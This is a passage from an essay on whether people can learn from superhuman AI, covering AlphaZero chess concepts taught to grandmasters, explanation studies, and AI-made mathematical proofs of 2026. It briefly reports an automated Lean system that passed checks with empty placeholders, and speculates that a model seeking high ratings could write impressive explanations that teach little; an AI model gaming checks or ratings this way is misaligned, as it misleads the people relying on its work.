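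To avoid ideas that AlphaZero had learned early, the researchers used only positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of the program disagreed about the best move. Most of the candidate ideas were still useless or applied to only one position, and two filters removed them.

The researchers checked each concept's teachability using an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in that concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

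To test for novelty, the researchers then kept only concepts whose weights they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

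| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 25% | 47% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king. In one continuation, this lets White sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained in their own words why provoking the pawn was clever. They had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and solved two of four new ones after it.

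The grandmasters received no verbal explanation of the concepts, and the researchers struggled to describe them, offering phrases such as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". So people can apparently learn something from a superhuman machine that nobody has managed to put into words. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that human language would be too poor to describe a superintelligence's ideas, although the grandmasters had spent their lives learning from chess positions.

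The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if we treat the 13 concepts as independent results, the published counts give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is considerably less certain than the paper indicates.

The experiment also falls short of Michie's criterion, because no comparable players studied the puzzles without AlphaZero's lines. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for hidden ideas for a living. The scoring might have missed some learning, since players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another.

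One grandmaster who got worse had found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, in which space mattered more than being a pawn behind. In a later puzzle on the same concept, they considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black could try to keep the extra material. The player seems to have understood the general idea but misjudged when it should override an ordinary rule of chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may need more examples.

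The teachability filter is the most important detail of the experiment for questions about superintelligence, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned from a few examples. Their success is evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman program knows, but it provides no evidence about the concepts that failed the filter. Many of those were probably worthless, but the filter would also have removed any valuable concept that was very hard to teach.

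### Explanations that didn't help

A machine's explanation can also leave people worse off, even when its subject is simple. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) invented the Island Game, which has the same underlying structure as noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming cells and win by holding three on the same island or three with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned these into text and pictures for people to study.

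How useful a rule was depended on how much work it took to apply. In one version of the rule for winning in two moves, the player makes a move after which the opponent can neither win at once nor stop the player from winning. Another version defines a pair as two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The player makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A player can apply this version by counting pairs, but the first requires trying out every reply in their head.

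Ai and colleagues call the range in which explanations help a "cognitive window". An explanation has to be short enough to learn and must not require people to keep track of too many steps when they apply it. People given explanations inside the window did significantly better than people who taught themselves, while those given explanations outside it did significantly worse. In the later paper, Ai, Langer and colleagues say that explanations become counterproductive when absorbing them takes more effort than solving the problem unaided.

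Bad explanations may make people worse at even a game as simple as noughts and crosses. If so, a failure to learn from a superintelligence would be weak evidence that its ideas were beyond human understanding, because the explanation might have been poor.

Ai, Langer and colleagues then tested whether language models could write the explanations, which had taken experts a lot of work in earlier studies. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good strategy is to choose tests that split the suspect parts in half. With eight suspect parts, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits on average. The researchers wanted to know whether people would learn this strategy and apply it to finding blockages in water pipes and searching for a number in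 an ordered list.

A program learned the strategy as formal rules, and several language models turned these rules into plain English. Other models scored these explanations, and the researchers picked from the best-rated ones after checking for errors. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 studied alone, 62 received the machine-written explanations and 42 received short ones written by human experts.

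The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. The only sign of a benefit was among the 56 participants who had done better on their first circuit problem, a subgroup separated out afterwards. In it, those given expert explanations scored higher on circuits than those who studied alone, but those given machine-written explanations did not. Splitting a sample after the fact often produces differences by chance, so this result needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

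The models wrote and judged these explanations in early 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the trial is weak evidence of how well AI can teach now. The more lasting finding is that the models acting as judges rated the machine-written explanations above handwritten ones that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments. The judges rewarded detail and structure, and didn't penalise length enough. A superintelligence that learned to explain by seeking high ratings could become very good at producing explanations that impress people but teach them little.

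### How big a gap can teaching bridge?

In all of these experiments, the learners already knew the rules and the goal. A Go professional who sees a strange move knows it is meant to help win the game and can play on to see whether it works. A superintelligence that described a Singularity might first have to explain what it was trying to do. Mathematical proofs produced by AI are a somewhat better comparison in this respect, because they can introduce new objects and new questions.

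The difference in ratings also exaggerates how much there is to teach. Part of a program's lead comes from examining enormous numbers of positions without getting tired, which no lesson can teach people to do. So although Go professionals closed only 30% of the gap, we can't tell from this whether the other 70% consists of ideas they couldn't understand.

Some of the results compare learners with larger and smaller gaps in skill between them and the machine. In Go, less skilled players gained more from programs, the opposite of what one would expect if a larger gap made learning harder. But weaker players also had more simple mistakes to correct. In the circuit trial, only the people who started out stronger seemed to benefit from explanations. Among the grandmasters, higher-rated players didn't improve more than lower-rated ones, although four people are far too few to establish a pattern.

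None of these experiments varied how far the teacher was ahead of its human students. This would be fairly easy to do in chess, because researchers can save copies of a program at each stage of its training. They could collect ideas that first appeared when the program was slightly better than the best humans, much better, and better still, including ideas that other networks found hard to learn. Some players would then study the program's explanations, while others of similar strength studied the same positions without them. If the benefit of the explanations shrank gradually as the program got stronger, better lessons or more time might make up for it. If the benefit vanished at some stage, and more time and better teachers didn't restore it, supporters of universality would find that hard to explain.

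## The record: AI-made mathematics of 2026 and whether people understood it

Ted Chiang's very short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", published in *Nature* in 2000, takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal. In the story, enhanced "metahumans" do all the original research, and the journal has not been sent any original research for 25 years. Human scientists spend their careers interpreting translated metahuman results, which puzzle even the best of them, or taking metahuman devices apart to see how they work.

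In 2026, mathematics came fairly close to the case of a far more intelligent observer describing its findings to humans. AI systems solved problems that people had worked on for decades, so the systems could report results that no person had been able to find. Their proofs are a better test than chess puzzles of whether a stronger mind can tell people what it has found, because a proof can introduce new mathematical objects and has to be written down.

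### The Jacobian conjecture

Suppose a rule turns three numbers x, y and z into three new numbers using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, implies that if two inputs that are close together never give the same output, then two inputs that are far apart never do either. The condition on nearby inputs holds if the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the rule stretches small volumes, is a constant other than zero.

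In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on X that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. It is 216 characters long, according to Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture*. The three outputs are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can check these outputs. For example, the third output for the second input is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had a computer check the example in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others did the same with different software on the day of the announcement.

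None of this checking explained why the example works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18. For it to be constant, roughly 1,300 coefficients must be zero, but a general polynomial of degree seven, the degree of this map, has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao wrote that the example looked like "a massive miracle" in this form.

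By 21 July, mathematicians had a geometric explanation, and Tao had written out a version that needs little specialist knowledge. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which of its three linear factors was the original. But if they know roughly what the original was, they can pick out the right factor, as long as the quadratic doesn't share it. So one can undo the multiplication locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. In Tao's construction, the three inputs above are the three ways to split the cubic s²t − t³/4.

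| Input (x, y, z) | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, and the rule has only three inputs, so Tao imposes two conditions on the coefficients. The pairs of polynomials that meet both conditions form a curved three-dimensional space. The counterexample works only if polynomials can relabel that space with three ordinary coordinates. Tao has essentially three choices for the second condition and finds that exactly one works. He can prove this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

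Two days after the announcement, people could rebuild the example and knew which close variants of it would fail, but there was one step they could verify without fully understanding. Other attempts got less far. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which terms appear in the formula but leave its coefficients as an open problem. In August, Tao titled his post about a counterexample to a different conjecture *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (What's new).

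### Unit distances

In 1946, Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing, for example, has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such a grid as n grows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the conjectured upper bound as n^(1+o(1)). This means that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs is below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

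An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by constructing arrangements with more pairs. It used class field towers from algebraic number theory, a subject mathematicians had developed for quite different purposes. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the day of the announcement, in which they verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had submitted it.

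The nine must have seen the proof before the public did, so the date doesn't show how long they needed. They wrote that experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before the field could absorb it. One of them, Will Sawin, wrote a separate paper that month on an explicit lower bound for the number of pairs, the kind of further use that distinguishes understanding a proof from checking it.

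The first machine-made proof may not have been the easiest to read, either. An Anthropic engineer said that another AI, Claude Mythos, could solve the problem with a "cute, simple proof", according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. If one machine's proof is hard to follow, that is therefore weak evidence that the result itself is difficult.

Both cases so far are counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports Gowers's argument that a counterexample requires something different from a proof that a statement always holds. Reporting a counterexample only requires describing one object, or one family of objects, for which the statement fails.

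### What a machine-checked proof gives its reader

In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that when he heard about the unit distance result, his first question was whether anyone had formalised it in Lean, but nobody had.

Lean's users write a theorem's statement and every step of its proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how this lets people break up a large problem, solve the pieces separately and combine the solutions with confidence. As with an interactive proof, the reader can be sure of the result without trusting or understanding whoever produced it.

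In November, Aaronson believed a proof he had not yet understood. A startup called Physical Superintelligence had announced that it had used a Claude model to prove a conjecture he made with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage in answering a certain kind of yes-or-no question about long random strings of bits. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, wrote that he believed the proof because it came with a Lean certificate and because other experts had already gone through it. Four of those experts had also written an exposition that he could start from.

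The certificate covers only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one people have in mind. Suppose someone asked for a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, but the code accidentally counted every odd number as prime. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, because any two consecutive odd numbers would be such a pair. To catch this, a person has to read the definitions but not the proof.

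Park describes two attempts to formalise the unit distance result. Lean's libraries lacked the number theory that one team's automated system needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check and proved nothing. Another team finished, but assumed the two deepest results about class fields without proving them. Those results are well established, so the theorem isn't in doubt, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed would not know about the assumptions.

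People also cannot learn from a certificate what a theorem implies about the world. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem rules out only one type of quantum speed-up, which most researchers already doubted. After the proof, a computer science professor told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", and later posted a partial correction.

### A result that arrived already digested

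One problem in computer science is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 1, 4, 6 and 9, for example, −7, 1 and 6 do. Good methods take time roughly proportional to the square of the list's length, and an old conjecture held that no method could be substantially faster. Another conjecture held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of places.

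On 5 October 2026, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted slightly faster algorithms for both problems, refuting both conjectures. For the list problem, the exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992, so doubling a long list multiplies the time bound by about 3.998 instead of 4. An Anthropic model had supplied the crucial idea, and the company paid Williams and Alman to write a digested version.

Anthropic did not post the model's undigested version, so outsiders can't tell how hard it would have been to follow. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, contrasts this with OpenAI's practice of publishing undigested proofs and leaving people to race to explain them. Anthropic's approach saves readers a lot of work, but it lets a company choose who explains its discoveries.

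### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the worst-case time of any algorithm for this problem grows exponentially with n. A better algorithm could slow the growth, but the time would still rise by some constant factor, on average, with each extra variable. Hundreds of papers use the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard too. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that one researcher, Daniel Lokshtanov, said about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

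Models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October 2026. OpenAI checked its proof in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, and both companies published on 26 October. In between, three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Even then, nobody had gone through all of the material. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper does, but it still refutes the hypothesis.

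The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in his October post "The Exponential Time Refutation" that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Before the end of the month, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) found that algorithms of this kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. The method takes time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), and the fraction log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97 for a million variables. The paper also adapts the method to count how many choices satisfy each possible number of conditions. According to the paper, this refutes a second hypothesis.

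By November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) had shown that many old arguments about hard problems survive in weaker form if one assumes a more cautious hypothesis from 1990. The result is useful, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than the October paper, which had to analyze the algorithm itself. The November result depends mainly on knowing that the original hypothesis is false.

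Impagliazzo was less pleased than his colleagues. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he said he would have preferred the discovery to come from "a human who could explain their thought process", which is often worth more than the solution. OpenAI has tried to supply something like this. According to Willison (2026), it published ten earlier proofs with a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from its unpublished reasoning. Lean can check the proofs but not the model's account of how it found them, and readers couldn't compare that account with the original reasoning. Impagliazzo, Paturi and a third expert, Ryan Williams, asked OpenAI for all its raw data on the 2026 refutation, and the company agreed to publish it.

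### Unique Games, from "alien craziness" to a three-hour lecture

On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. Aaronson counts 372 results, and Enter.co counts 722 manuscripts. Aaronson says the model tried 4,000 problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, spending about three hours on each one it solved. He wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

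One of them settled Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns equations that fix the difference between two unknowns, with numbers wrapping round as on a clock face. On a five-hour clock, the equations x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1 and x₁ − x₃ = 3 can't all hold, because the first two make x₁ − x₃ equal 2. The conjecture is that on a large enough clock, even if some solution satisfies 99% of a list of such equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is as hard as a wide class of famously difficult problems.

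Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on this since about 2009. On the evening of the release, she texted him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Claims that belonged together were scattered through it, and many citations were irrelevant. She called the new code at the centre of the paper "some alien craziness". The code writes information with built-in redundancy so that a few spot checks can catch errors.

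She then worked on almost nothing else for three weeks, together with Khot, other specialists and the AI model GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she had given two talks on the proof, and on 4 November she gave a three-hour public lecture. Her summary now described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test", after a code that specialists already knew. She could explain where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code gets past those obstacles, and she picked out ingredients that might be useful elsewhere. She didn't reach the soundness analysis, the part of the proof showing that wrong answers get caught, in the lecture, and other experts were still working on a full written account.

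This is the best-documented case of people learning to follow a machine's proof, because the raw version was public and the first reader's bafflement is on record. Much of the difficulty came from how the proof was written. Some came from new ideas, which people with years of preparation understood after several weeks of full-time work.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, the way hyperbolic growth reaches infinity. Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* compares this to a simulated car that accelerates to 50 mph, then to 60, then instantly to infinite speed. Anyone watching would conclude that the simulation had broken down.

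On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that such a breakdown can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. More than seven weeks later, the physicist Matt Strassler wrote in a post on Planet Musings (2026) that even the version intended for people was excessively complicated and hard to interpret.

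Klainerman, who works on equations of this kind, thinks there may not be much to learn from the Navier–Stokes proof. He expects the flows in it to be highly unphysical and probably unstable, so people would learn little about real fluids from them. He compares two nineteenth-century results about equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve them, and Évariste Galois explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, but they use Galois's ideas all the time. If Klainerman is right, people may leave the Navier–Stokes proof unexplained because it doesn't interest them enough, rather than because they can't understand it.

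With AI assistance, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that similar breakdowns can happen in three related sets of equations, again with a smooth outside force, and checked the proofs in Lean. Klainerman reports that Buckmaster felt pressure to release their results before the two had time to make the generated proofs readable, so some of the unreadable mathematics of 2026 resulted from competition.

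### More proofs than readers

If each of the 372 results in the October release needed as much work as Unique Games, counted as four specialists for three weeks, the total would be about 86 person-years. The world has enough mathematicians to do this, but most couldn't help with any particular proof, and the next release might come in a few weeks. Strassler expects that tens of thousands of such papers a month would bring the mathematical sciences to a halt.

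Papers people write with AI's help add to the strain. Klainerman warns that their growing number threatens to overwhelm journals, because writing a paper with AI can take far less time than checking it. An anonymous early-career mathematician reported on Planet Musings having solved so many open problems with GPT in a month that the usual incentives called for ten papers in one semester, which the mathematician thought was "clearly wrong". The number of papers is a poor measure of how hard the ideas are, but specialists who have to sort through a larger number of routine papers have less time to explain the deep ones.

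Outside mathematics, people usually have to test a new idea by experiment as well as understand it. Strassler points out that even if AI invented seven new theories of quantum gravity, we would need experiments to find out which, if any, applies to our universe. If a superintelligence reported on chemistry or medicine, people might understand the report quickly and still wait years to find out whether it was true. Lean can't shorten that wait, because it checks only whether conclusions follow from stated assumptions.

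Park is more worried about the supply of people who can understand proofs. Park calls a proof "a product" and understanding "a capacity" that people develop only through years of training. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its intake by more than half. Park also describes researchers who trained a small neural network on clock arithmetic and then worked out what it had learned. The network had developed a method based on rotations around a circle, which the researchers could recognise only because they already knew Fourier analysis, the branch of mathematics it came from. By this argument, a society that trains fewer mathematicians would understand less of what machines produce, even if the machines stayed the same.

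Fear that AI will solve a problem first may also discourage mathematicians from sharing ideas. Tao warned, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to beat them to it. Researchers might respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. That could leave fewer people able to explain a new proof, because those best placed to do so have often been discussing the problem for years.

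AI may supply some of the missing explanations. The anonymous mathematician with ten papers to publish has also asked GPT to break down many proofs step by step, and says it does "a phenomenal job". Long, forbidding proofs predate AI-made mathematics. Klainerman and his colleagues' proof about the stability of black holes runs to well over 2,000 pages, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter, more conceptual one.

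### How far the record reaches

People understood several of these results within days or weeks, though usually only partly at first. That is much better than Chiang's story would suggest, but the conditions were favourable.

People had posed every problem here and defined its terms. When OpenAI's model produced an answer about unit distances, people already knew what points and distances were. A superintelligence describing a Singularity would have to decide what was worth describing, and might need terms for things that people had never thought to define.

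The models had also learned from human mathematics. Class field towers came from the human literature, and even the "alien" code was related to one in the textbooks. AlphaZero, by contrast, had learned chess without human games before grandmasters learned from it. A system that developed its mathematics without human texts would be a harder test of whether people can understand AI-made mathematics, but nobody has yet had to read proofs from such a system.

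Aaronson also noted that the October list didn't include a proof that P ≠ NP, the greatest open problem in his field. The model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried. It had outdone people on many particular questions, but it is probably still far closer to human intelligence than the minds Vinge imagined when he wrote about goldfish.

The well-known cases are probably unrepresentative too. Moshkovitz took on the Unique Games proof because she had spent much of her career on the problem. A proof that nobody can restate gets no lecture and no simpler version, and few people outside its field will hear of it. We would learn more from a random sample of the 372 results than from the famous ones. The sample would still be hard to interpret, since a result may lack a human account only because nobody has tried to write one.

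In several cases people relied on AI to understand what AI had done. Moshkovitz used Astra to pull together claims from different parts of the paper, and Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian example and confirm some of his calculations. Both could then explain the ideas to others in their own terms, so their understanding was still real. But the record is better evidence of what experts can grasp with a machine's help than of what they could have grasped alone.

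It is also weak evidence about whether everyone else understood the results. Aaronson, a leading theorist, expects never to understand most of those from outside his own fields. Long before any machine had proved a theorem, most mathematicians did not understand most of one another's work.
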